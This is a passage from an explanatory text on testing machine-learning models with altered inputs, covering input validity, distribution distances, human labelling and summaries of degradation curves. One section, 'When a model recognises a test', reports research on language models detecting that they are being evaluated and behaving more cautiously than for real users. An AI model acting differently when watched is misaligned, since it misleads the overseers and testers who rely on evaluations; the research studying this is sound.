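An altered photograph may be close to its original, or it may be plausible as a photograph in its own right. The altered set as a whole may also be close to the real set. An input can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 street photographs in one of these ways:

| Change to each photograph | Close to its original? | Plausible as a photograph? | Set close to the real set? |
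|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one road sign upside down | yes | no | nearly |
| Swap it for another photograph from the set | no | yes | yes |
| Darken it slightly, as at dusk | yes | yes | no |

Swapping leaves the set of pictures unchanged, but a picture of a lorry may now have the answer "bus", so comparing whole sets can't confirm that the answers are correct. Darkening makes the set less like the real one, as a test of poor light is meant to do, so the useful comparison is with real photographs taken at dusk.

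*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) uses a different requirement, validity. An input is valid if someone who knows the field can confidently give it one of the possible answers. A crudely edited image of a dog may look unrealistic and still be valid, because anyone can see that it's a dog. An edit may also change the correct answer while leaving the input valid, so the tester has to check the answer separately.

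### Distances for a single input

The simplest distance between an altered image and its original is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. It can be badly misleading about whether the image's meaning has changed. For example, suppose a 28 by 28 image shows a handwritten 1 on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adding a white stroke of ten pixels can turn the 1 into a 7, with an error of 10/784 = 0.013. Lightening 700 background pixels by 0.15 leaves an obvious 1 but gives a larger error of 700 × 0.15²/784 = 0.020.

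Embedding distance compares the features that a pre-trained network computes from the two images. It usually reacts less to a lighter background and more to a new shape, though this depends on what the network has learned. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen measures of both types. Nine work on pixel values, including structural similarity, which compares edges, textures and patterns, and the other four use trained networks.

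Checking whether an altered input is plausible requires comparing it with real data in general, not just with the original input. One way is to train an autoencoder on real images. The autoencoder reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an implausible image. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators of this kind. SelfOracle uses the errors on the training images to set an error threshold that only about 0.01% of them would exceed. DAIV also uses images from outside the domain to set its threshold.

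DAIV rejected 59 of 99 altered digits that people had recognised, apparently because the backgrounds were no longer completely black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four that people said showed no real object. The autoencoders had learned so many small features from ImageNet's varied images that they could reconstruct even a meaningless patchwork of those features.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over validators and datasets. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time by the same average, because people judged most of the images valid.

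### Distances between two sets

The Wasserstein distance measures how much it costs to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. For distributions P and Q,

W_p(P, Q)^p = min over π of Σ d(x, y)^p · π(x, y).

Here π(x, y) is the share of the population that a plan moves from x to y, and d(x, y) is how far it has to go. The plan must start from P and end with Q, and the minimum picks the cheapest one. Suppose the applicants in a real and a synthetic table have these incomes:

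| | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Synthetic | 40% | 30% | 30% |

With p = 1, one of the optimal plans moves 20% of the applicants from $30,000 to $50,000. The distance is 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000. If the synthetic table had the extra 20% at $40,000 instead, the distance would be $2,000, even though the same share of applicants moved. With p = 2, long moves count for more, so the optimal plan moves 20% from $30,000 to $40,000 and another 20% from $40,000 to $50,000. The distance is then √(0.4 × 10,000²), or about $6,300.

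Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use this distance to keep altered tables plausible. They choose a new average for a column and find the nearest distribution that has it. With p = 2, this means adding the same amount to every row of that column. The shift preserves the column's spread and its correlations with other columns, but not exact formulas that link them, so it can still produce impossible loan records like the one described earlier. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee that each record is plausible. It also doesn't supply correct answers for the shifted rows, so Monteiro and Loubes track how often the model predicts a high income instead of how often it is right.

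For images, testers usually compute the FID, the measure used earlier to compare generated pictures with real ones. A network turns every image into a vector of features, and the program fits a normal distribution to the features of each set. FID is the squared Wasserstein distance, with p = 2, between the two fitted distributions:

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½).

The vectors μ are the average features of the real and synthetic sets, the matrices Σ are their covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Because FID uses only means and covariances, it can be close to zero for two quite different sets, and a few absurd images among thousands hardly affect it.

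Two finite samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution, so a two-sample test estimates whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, compares several such tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for one feature. In the income table, 60% of real applicants and 40% of synthetic ones earn $30,000 or less, so the gap is 0.2. With many features, the program runs one test for each, and some will look significant by chance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide the significance level by the number of tests, so with 32 features a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.0016.

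The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all features at once. It uses a similarity κ between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

MMD² = (average κ within the real set) + (average κ within the synthetic set) − 2 × (average κ between the sets).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. The program shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times, recomputing the result each time, to find out how large a value chance could produce. Rabanser and colleagues found that tests worked best on images when a pre-trained classifier had first reduced each image to a short list of outputs.

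### A classifier trained to tell real from synthetic

A tester can also train a new classifier to tell the two sets apart. Rabanser and colleagues train the classifier on half of each set and test it on the other half. If the sets are the same size and nothing distinguishes them, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 500 held-out images, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 57% would be strong evidence of a difference. The tester should keep an original and its altered version in the same half, because training on one may raise the classifier's accuracy on the other.

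The classifier's accuracy is more informative than its statistical significance. With 50,000 held-out images, even 51% would be significant, though the classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. An accuracy of 99% could have a cause as trivial as a difference in file compression. The images that the classifier most confidently labels synthetic often help to find the cause. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest labelling these images by hand and running the model under test on them, since many differences between datasets are harmless. An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets match, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

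### Checking the answers

People can judge whether an altered picture still shows a bus, but having them check every image is expensive. *DiffGAN* (2024), which generates images on which two models disagree, therefore has three experts label each image in a sample, and accepts an image if at least two call it valid. It then resamples the labelled images many times, with replacement, to estimate a likely range for the share of valid images in the whole set. If 30 of 300 sampled images are invalid, then roughly 7% to 13% of the whole set is probably invalid.

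Specialised fields need experts as well as ordinary labellers to check altered inputs. Ghobari and colleagues worked with SmartInside AI, a company that makes software for finding faults in power-grid equipment. Two labellers with about three hours' training rejected images that were distorted or contained invented objects. They couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after a program had added snow, so the company's experts checked every image the labellers had passed.

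An independent model can do some of the checking if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the model under test, which is why Dünkel and colleagues kept networks trained on ImageNet out of their filter. Ghobari and colleagues trained a small classifier on their thirteen distance measures and had it refer uncertain images to a person. On the power-grid images, 96% of the final judgements were correct when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. Human labels count as correct by definition, so at the 96% level the classifier misjudged about 5% of the images it handled alone. On small CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 49% of the images to reach 96% and 82% to reach 99%.

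The easiest check is to make inputs whose answer follows from how the tester made them, as with the arithmetic templates and the faulty thermometer. Rules for altering pixels offer a weaker guarantee. For example, DeepXplore, one of the programs that Riccio and Tonella tested, has a rule for imitating changes in lighting that turned some images almost completely white or black.

### How often generators produce invalid inputs

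Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge images from five test generators, with two people for each image. The images imitated MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal variables of a generative model, and DeepJanus bends the outlines of a digit. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of images that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their original answer.

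| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Sinvad's house numbers are the clearest case of realistic inputs whose correct answer has changed. Nine out of ten were recognisable numbers, but only 9% of these still showed the original digit. When the classifier gave a different answer for the rest, it may have read the new digit correctly.

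The validity figures are probably too high because Riccio and Tonella excluded images on which the two judges disagreed, about a quarter of the images for SVHN. The judges agreed on only 10 of 20 ImageNet images from Sinvad and found 6 of those 10 valid, which gives a validity of 60%. If disagreement means that nobody can confidently name the object, validity drops to 6 of 20, or 30%.

The label figures, on the other hand, look worse than they would for an ordinary altered set. The generators search for images that the classifier labels differently from the original, and changing an image's true class is an easy way to produce one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 altered images no longer belong to their original class, and the classifier changes its answer on all 50 and on 95 of the others. Only 5% of the images then have a wrong label, but they make up about a third of the 145 apparent failures.

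In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 judges. They also searched for images that the classifier got wrong, but kept disputed images in the total. Their reported counts give the following shares of apparent failures that were valid and kept their class, at the larger of two step sizes.

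| Images | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| SVHN | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The autoencoder's ImageNet figures rest on only 14 and 25 images. Diffusion models did well on pizzas and very badly on house numbers, so a generator's good results on one kind of picture are weak evidence that it will do well on another. Smaller steps weren't reliably safer. Making the starting step ten times smaller raised the diffusion model's share from 4% to 23% on house numbers but lowered it from 43% to 37% on CIFAR-10.

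More recent generators still produce some images that no longer match their original labels. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) compared their method with two others on ImageNet classes. People saw the original class in 79% of the images from the new method, compared with 46% and 29% for the other two. The three methods ranked in the same order on structural similarity to the starting images, so distance measures do give some information about whether labels still hold. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

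Some studies cover altered images that no search had selected for fooling a classifier:

- Of 6,493 power-grid photographs to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow, Ghobari and colleagues report that 54.2% were valid.
- In a second dataset, with CIFAR-10 images altered by fixed rules such as frost and contrast, 80.7% kept their answer. People had at most 200 milliseconds for each image, so haste may explain part of the loss.
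- *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters photographs with a language model and a diffusion model, reports that 299 of 300 sampled ImageNet pictures kept their class. In its driving scenes, pedestrians survived in 84.6% of cases, but that means 11 of 13, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

The requirements also differed. An altered power-grid image had to preserve a crack, while an altered ImageNet picture only had to still show its labeled object, such as a pizza. Because the rates vary so much, a tester can't rely on one from another study and has to check a sample of the actual test set.

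### How invalid inputs bias a score

Let q be the share of altered inputs that have lost their class, a the model's accuracy on the valid ones, and b the share of spoiled inputs on which the model still gives the old answer. The measured score is

m = (1 − q)·a + q·b.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 altered images no longer belong to their labeled class, and a model gets 80% of the other 900 right but never predicts the old label for those 100. It scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, eight points too low. If the model instead predicts "bus" from the street alone, it might give the old label for all 100, and its score would be 82%, two points too high.

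Filtering out the spoiled images can replace one bias with another. At the CNS-Bench filter's rates, the filter in this example removes 88 of the spoiled images and 108 of the valid ones.

| Images scored | Number | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |
| Valid images only | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| After the filter, if it removes valid images at random | 804 | 634 | 79% |
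| After the filter, if it removes only valid images that the model fails | 804 | 720 | 90% |

In the last row, the filter distorts the measured accuracy more than the spoiled images did. Actual results will usually fall between the last two rows, because images that are hard for the model are often hard for the filter too. A tester can avoid this problem by having people label a random sample and scoring the model on the valid images in it. With 270 valid images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points.

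Both biases can distort a degradation curve, because stronger changes tend to destroy more objects. If the share of spoiled images rises from zero to 30%, and the model stays at 80% accuracy on valid images but never gives the original answer on spoiled ones, its score falls from 80% to 56%. The model handles valid images as well as before, but the drop makes it look brittle. The tester therefore needs a labelled sample at every strength of change.

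### When a model recognises a test

A language model may react to signs that it is being tested, just as an image classifier may react to traces of the generator in a picture. It might then work more carefully or behave more cautiously than it would for an ordinary user, so its score would not reflect its normal behaviour even if every question were valid. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

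The same paper looks for this awareness inside six models by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activations to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, which means it scored a randomly chosen evaluation prompt higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The probe is a version of the real-or-synthetic classifier described above and has the same limitation. It shows that the model's activations differ between the two groups, but the difference may reflect style or subject, and the model may not act on it.

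*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably leading models recognise evaluations and how easily each benchmark can be identified as a test, using transcripts from several deployment sources alongside current safety evaluations. A tester of gradual change could apply the same method to real requests before and after altering them. If models classify the altered requests as tests no more often than the originals, recognition is unlikely to explain a fall in performance. If they do so more often as the alterations get stronger, for instance because a program's typing errors don't look like a person's, the degradation curve mixes the effect of the errors with the effect of recognising a test.

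## Measuring how performance falls as the change grows

A tester who has checked the altered inputs can run the model on them and draw its degradation curve. The height of the curve at strength s is

acc(s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ,ₛ) = yᵢ],

where xᵢ,ₛ is original i altered at strength s, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. ImageNet-C gives fifteen such curves for every model, one for each kind of change, so researchers usually condense them into a few figures. Two models can share one of these figures and still behave very differently.

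### Two curves with the same average

Suppose two classifiers get these percentages of photographs right as fog thickens:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 55 | 26 |
| Model B | 85 | 82 | 78 | 73 | 68 | 64 |

The usual summaries of the two curves are:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over strengths 0 to 5 | 75 | 75 |
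| Mean over strengths 1 to 5 | 71 | 73 |
| Mean over strengths 1 to 5, divided by the unaltered score | 75% | 86% |
| Strength at which accuracy reaches 70% | 3.55 | 3.60 |
| Largest fall between neighbouring strengths | 33 | 5 |
| Mean weighted by expected frequency | 92 | 82 |

The mean does not show at which strengths the errors occur. Model A scores at least ten points higher than B up to strength 3 and then drops sharply, while B declines slowly. Leaving strength 0 out of the mean puts B two points ahead, because A's high starting score no longer counts.

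The 70% threshold captures one point on each curve, and a different threshold would give a different result. With a threshold of 90%, A stays above it until strength 2.5, while B is below it even on clear photographs. With a threshold of 60%, A drops below it at about 3.85 and B never does. The largest fall does show A's collapse, but not that A is the better model in light fog.

The last row is for a case where 50% of the photographs in use are clear and strengths 1 to 5 make up 25, 15, 7, 2 and 1%. A then leads by ten points. Thick fog (4 and 5) would have to make up about 35% of the photographs, not 3%, before B did better on average, if the proportions within mild fog (0 to 3) and within thick fog stayed the same. The thickest fog barely affects the weighted mean, but if all the photographs taken in it come from the same morning, A will get three out of four wrong that morning.

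Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting each change by how often it occurs in the real world, but ImageNet-C averages results over five strengths with equal weight. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) lists the role of likelihood as an open question and criticises such averages because they hide how fast performance falls.

Weights can also change which model looks best in real tests. Windmann and colleagues normally draw the strength of a sensor fault evenly between 0 and 1. When they favoured mild faults instead, lowering the mean strength from 1/2 to 1/3, a different model had the lowest error under its worst fault on two of their four datasets. On the wind-turbine data, the new leader was ahead by only 0.001. The change was clearer on the road-traffic data, where PatchTST, which had the lowest error on unaltered readings,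 overtook ModernTCN, which had the lower error of the two under even weighting.

### Losses in points and losses in proportion

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, gave two of these summaries their usual names. For N_c kinds of change at N_s strengths, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

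mPC = (1 / (N_c · N_s)) · Σ_c Σ_s P_c,s and rPC = mPC / P_clean,

where P is the model's score. Neither average includes strength 0.

Michaelis and colleagues gave an object detector a bigger image-processing network and tested it on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and placing objects, rose from 36.3 to 41.3 on unaltered photographs and from 18.2 to 23.4 on altered ones. Both versions lost about 18 points, so the bigger network was no more robust when measured by points lost. But rPC rose from 50% to 57%, because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score. The benchmark requires developers to report the clean score along with mPC and rPC, so readers can see whether a higher rPC comes from a smaller loss or a higher clean score.

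### Dividing by a reference model

ImageNet-C compares every model with AlexNet, the older network mentioned earlier. If Eₛ,c is a model's error rate at strength s of change c, its corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ Eₛ,c(model) / Σₛ Eₛ,c(AlexNet).

The mean of the fifteen values is the mCE, which is 100% for AlexNet and 76.7% for a ResNet-50. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on unaltered photographs:

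Relative CE_c = Σₛ (Eₛ,c(model) − E_clean(model)) / Σₛ (Eₛ,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference model would do, but the choice determines the weight of each kind of change. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which determine the weights. The last two columns show how many percentage points a model gains on one kind of change when it makes one fewer error per hundred photographs.

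| Kind of change | AlexNet's error | Gain in CE | Gain in relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Suppose two developers each improve the same model. One removes 10 errors per hundred under brightness changes, and the other removes 15 per hundred under impulse noise. The first developer's model gets the lower mCE, although it makes more errors overall. In the relative version of mCE, an error under brightness changes counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise.

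AlexNet's low accuracy on clean photographs also affects the relative score. A ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on all fifteen kinds of corruption, yet its relative mCE, calculated from the published figures, is about 105%. Under impulse noise, for example, it loses 53 points and AlexNet loses 49. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that relative robustness hardly changed between the two networks. But AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean photographs right, so 49 points is most of what it could lose, while the ResNet-50 could lose 76. Some of the ResNet-50's apparent fragility may reflect this difference.

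### Counting changes of answer

The measure for ImageNet-P's sequences of tiny changes is the flip probability. With m sequences of n frames each, it is

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)], with j running from 2 to n.

For noise, the clean frame replaces xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

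In a sequence of 31 frames of a bus, a classifier that switches once from "bus" to "lorry" halfway through has a flip probability of 1/30, or 3%. One that alternates between the two at every frame has a flip probability of 100%, though both are right about half the time. A classifier that answers "lorry" throughout is always wrong but gets a perfect 0%. The flip probability therefore measures only steadiness and has to be read alongside accuracy.

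### Failure points and recoveries

The degradation curve describes a whole set of inputs. For a single input x, the failure point is, as Dünkel and colleagues define it,

s* = min{s : f(xₛ) is wrong}.

Even a good model fails at different strengths of change on different inputs. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) attributes this to how far each input is from the decision boundary. A photograph close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. If many photographs fail at the same strength, the performance curve drops suddenly.

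The following invented results for 100 photographs show how failure points relate to accuracy.

| Strength | Wrong at this strength | First failure at this strength | Failed at this strength or earlier | Failed earlier but right now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | 18 | 46 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 24 | 70 | 10 |

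At strength 5 the model gets 40 photographs right, but it got only 30 of those right at every lower strength too. It got the other ten wrong at some lower strength and then recovered. Without recoveries, the second and fourth columns would be identical, and the failure points would contain the same information as the accuracy curve. A histogram of first failures should therefore count each photograph once, at the lowest strength where the model gets it wrong, because counting every wrong answer would reproduce the accuracy curve upside down.

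Thirty photographs have no failure point within the tested range, so the tester can't calculate a mean without guessing where they would fail. The tester can still find the median, which is 5 because 46 photographs have failed by strength 4 and 70 by strength 5. The model got the five photographs with a failure point of 0 wrong before any change, so they belong in a separate group if the tester is measuring sensitivity to fog.

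A model that misclassifies an image at one strength may classify it correctly at a higher one for several reasons. It may guess the right class by luck, or the strength scale may not apply more of the same change at each step, as with ImageNet-C's saturation corruption. The program also often draws a new random pattern at each strength, so the model can fail at level 2 because noise covers a bus's wheels, then succeed at level 3, where the noise falls elsewhere. Using the same pattern at every strength and only scaling it up removes this last cause.

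Drawing a new random pattern at each strength also makes the failure point depend on how many strengths the tester tries. If each pattern has an independent 2% chance of causing an error, about 10% of the photographs will have failed after five strengths and 33% after twenty, even though neither the model nor the difficulty has changed. A tester who wants a cautious operating limit may still prefer the first failure. To show when the model stops working for good, the tester should also report the highest strength at which the model gets each photograph right.

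### Twenty strengths and a naive predictor

A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure from readings that are easier to get, such as heart rate from wristband sensors. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, test such models with MuViS-C, a benchmark of nine datasets on subjects such as air quality, batteries, a chemical plant and racing cars. It applies ten kinds of sensor fault to one channel at a time, at twenty strengths from 0.05 to 1. At full strength, a bias fault adds three standard deviations to every reading.

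The benchmark has three measures. It takes mPC and rPC from Michaelis and colleagues but calculates them from the root-mean-square error, so lower values are better and an rPC of 1 means no loss. The new measure, s_cross, compares the model with a naive predictor that always gives the average of the training data:

s_cross = min{s : RMSE_d,c,s ≥ RMSE_naive for some fault d and channel c}.

The failure point for the whole model is the lowest strength at which at least one combination of fault and channel makes the model no better than a constant guess. Brandt and colleagues take the minimum because an average could hide a single disastrous combination. Their heart-rate results, in beats per minute, show how far the measures can disagree.

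| Model | Clean error | mPC | rPC | s_cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| TST | 6.9 | 12.5 | 1.82 | 0.50 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1.31 | none |
| CatBoost | 9.0 | 11.5 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

ModernTCN, a convolutional network, more than doubles its error under faults but is still the most accurate model. PatchTSMixer loses only 10% on average, the best rPC in the table, but its error already passes the naive predictor's, about 23 beats according to the published ratios, at the lowest fault strength. mPC averages over sixty curves, one for each pairing of six channels with ten faults, so an error of 23 beats at every strength on one curve would add only about 0.2 beats to PatchTSMixer's mPC.

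However, a crossing at s = 0.05 may be a response to a large change in the input. The benchmark's hard fault replaces a channel with the constant 3s, measured in standard deviations. Even at s = 0.05, this removes every real reading from that sensor, and raising s only changes the value at which the channel is stuck. The input therefore doesn't approach the original as s approaches zero, as it should on a strength scale. Hard faults were also the most damaging kind overall, so they may account for some of the earliest crossings. Separate crossing strengths for each kind of fault would show whether they do.

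The measure also depends on how much better a model is than the naive baseline at the start. On the chemical-plant data, XGBoost crosses that baseline once its error has grown by about 31%, whereas ModernTCN's heart-rate error has to grow more than ninefold. The number of channels also matters. The racing-car data have 22, which gives 220 curves and more chances for one to cross early.

Across the nine datasets, all six models in the table did worse than the naive predictor under at least one fault. XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many small decision trees, had the best average ranks for mPC. ModernTCN was the most accurate on unaltered readings but had the worst rPC, averaging 2.11 against 1.28 for XGBoost. Brandt and colleagues found statistically significant differences between models in mPC and rPC but not in s_cross (p = 0.19), so a ranking by s_cross alone would be weak evidence.

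They also trained three versions of TST to withstand faults. Counting these, 19 of the 81 model-dataset combinations crossed at 0.05, so this grid, like ImageNet-C's, is too coarse near zero to rank those 19.

### Comparing results on the same originals

A tester who compares two models, or one model at two strengths, should use the same originals for both and analyse them in pairs. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 photographs at strength 3:

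| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 825 | 55 |
| A wrong | 30 | 90 |

A scores 88.0% and B 85.5%. The 915 photographs on which they agree don't affect the difference d = (55 − 30)/1,000 = 2.5 points. Its standard error is

SE = √((55 + 30)/1,000 − d²) / √1,000 = 0.9 points,

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 points. An analysis that treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of photographs would give a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from −0.5 to 5.5. The data are the same, but only the paired analysis rules out a tie.

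Windmann and colleagues measure error on clean and faulty versions of the same sample of 10,000 test windows. They compare each method for improving robustness with an ordinary model of the same design.

Results for altered copies of the same photograph are correlated. For example, a bus that is hard to see at strength 2 is usually hard to see at strength 3. A thousand photographs at five strengths give 5,000 results, but if the results for each photograph have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, they give only as much information about the mean over strengths as about 5,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 1,470, independent results. Treating all 5,000 as independent would make the standard error of that mean just over half what it should be.

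The bootstrap, which Długosz and colleagues applied to arithmetic templates, avoids this if the tester draws originals at random, with replacement, and keeps all the altered versions of each original with it. After each draw of 1,000 originals, the tester recalculates the curve and every summary. The middle 95% of a summary's values from a few thousand draws gives its interval.

Neighbouring windows of sensor data may share most of their readings, so it is safer to resample whole stretches of time than single windows. Brandt and colleagues use 200 resamples, which is enough for a mean, but each end of a 95% interval then depends on only about five values.

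Chance errors bias summaries that pick out an extreme, making the largest fall look bigger and the first crossing appear at a weaker change. If a curve truly falls five points at every step and each measured fall has a standard error of three points, the largest of five measured falls will average more than eight points. The bias grows with the number of strengths, channels and kinds of change. A tester can reduce it by finding the steepest step on one half of the originals and measuring its size on the other half.

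### Repeating the training, the alteration and the answer

D'Amour and colleagues found differences between retrained copies of a model, which resampling photographs doesn't capture. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on Beijing air-quality data with three random seeds. Its error on unaltered readings ranged only from 0.330 to 0.338. But the most damaging fault in the readings multiplied that error by 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 across the three seeds.

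For the seed that gave 3.46, they compared 14 versions of the model with almost equal validation scores. Four combined a wide network with a high learning rate. For all four, the worst fault was a single false spike, and the average multiplier was 2.39. The other ten performed worst under noise and averaged 1.33. The seed had affected which settings the developer's selection procedure chose, and scores on unaltered data did not reveal the problem. Most other models were steadier, with a range of at most 0.118 across seeds in 18 of 20 cases.

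Drawing new test windows and random faults for the same trained models mattered much less. It changed the worst-fault multiplier by at most 0.04 on average on any dataset, though which fault was worst sometimes changed.

Retraining is most important where the curve is steep, because a small shift in the breaking point then causes a large change in accuracy. In their experiment with noisy digits, Li and colleagues also trained twenty ResNet-50 networks in the ordinary way. The three that did best at noise step 4 averaged 97.4% accuracy at that step, 84.0% at step 5 and 54.8% at step 6. The spread between them grew from 0.3 to 5.5 to 14.6 points. Choosing the three by their accuracy at step 4 probably exaggerates the later fall a little, but it can't account for a fall of nearly 43 points.

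The randomness in language models' answers adds a further source of error. Let pᵢ be the probability of a right answer to question i. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √((V_between + V_within / k) / n),

where V_between is the variance of pᵢ across questions and V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Take 200 questions with an average score of 80%, V_between = 0.10 and V_within = 0.06. One run per question gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and sixteen runs only reduce it to 2.3. More questions would help more.

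Repeated runs are much more useful for measuring a fall between two strengths, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel. If the change makes every question harder by the same amount and V_within stays at 0.06, the standard error of the fall is 2.4 points with one run and 0.6 with sixteen. In practice the change affects some questions more than others, so the gain is smaller.

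When answers vary by chance, a single wrong answer is also weak evidence of a failure point. The tester can define s* as the lowest strength at which the success rate over k runs drops below a chosen limit, such as 50%. A pharmacy might set the limit at 100%, so that all k runs must succeed, as in pass^k.

### When the grid is too coarse

The estimate that Model A's accuracy falls to 70% at strength 3.55 assumes a straight line between the measurements at 3 and 4. The measurements establish only that accuracy crosses 70% somewhere in that interval. It may decline steadily, or stay at 88% until 3.9 and then drop sharply.

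Testing more strengths between the existing ones can distinguish these cases. If performance falls smoothly, halving the distance between strengths roughly halves each fall, so B's largest fall would shrink from 5 points to about 2.5. A real jump stays the same size however closely the strengths are spaced. The largest fall therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the spacing, which differs between the two benchmarks in this section.

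The quickest way to locate a jump is to test the midpoint, keep the half with the larger fall and repeat. If A scores 86% at 3.5, most of the fall lies between 3.5 and 4. Four steps narrow the interval from 1 to 1/16. This requires a program that can apply the change at any strength, as the rule for Gaussian noise can. A tester who has only ImageNet-C's finished files is limited to its five levels.

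Averaging can hide a sudden drop in performance, even when the strength of the change increases in small steps. Suppose each of ten kinds of change lowers a model's score by 40 points in a single step, but each at a different strength. The average score then falls by only four points at a time, which looks like a gradual decline. The same happens when averaging over several trained copies of a model whose scores drop at slightly different strengths. Plotting each curve separately, or measuring the largest single-step drop on each before averaging, keeps the sudden drops visible.

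## What a result says about changes that were not tested

A degradation curve covers only one kind of change, up to the strongest level tested. People who rely on the result usually also want to know about changes that were not tested, for example, whether a classifier that copes with fog at level 3 will cope with fog at level 4, or with snow.

### Slightly stronger changes

Li and colleagues designed their noisy-digit experiment to test how well a model's accuracy under a mild change predicts its accuracy under a stronger one. The networks trained only on clean digits and digits with the faintest noise. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise rose by 0.08 at each step, reaching 0.8 at step 10. The 2023 experiment used a four-layer network with about 370,000 parameters and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million, both small by current standards.

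Besides ordinary training, they tried more than 20 methods of domain generalisation, which aim to help a model cope with data unlike its training data. For each method they again picked the three networks out of 20 that did best at step 4. A developer whose noisiest data is only mildly noisy would choose a model in much the same way. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen three, in per cent, for ordinary training and four of the other methods. Guessing would give about 10%.

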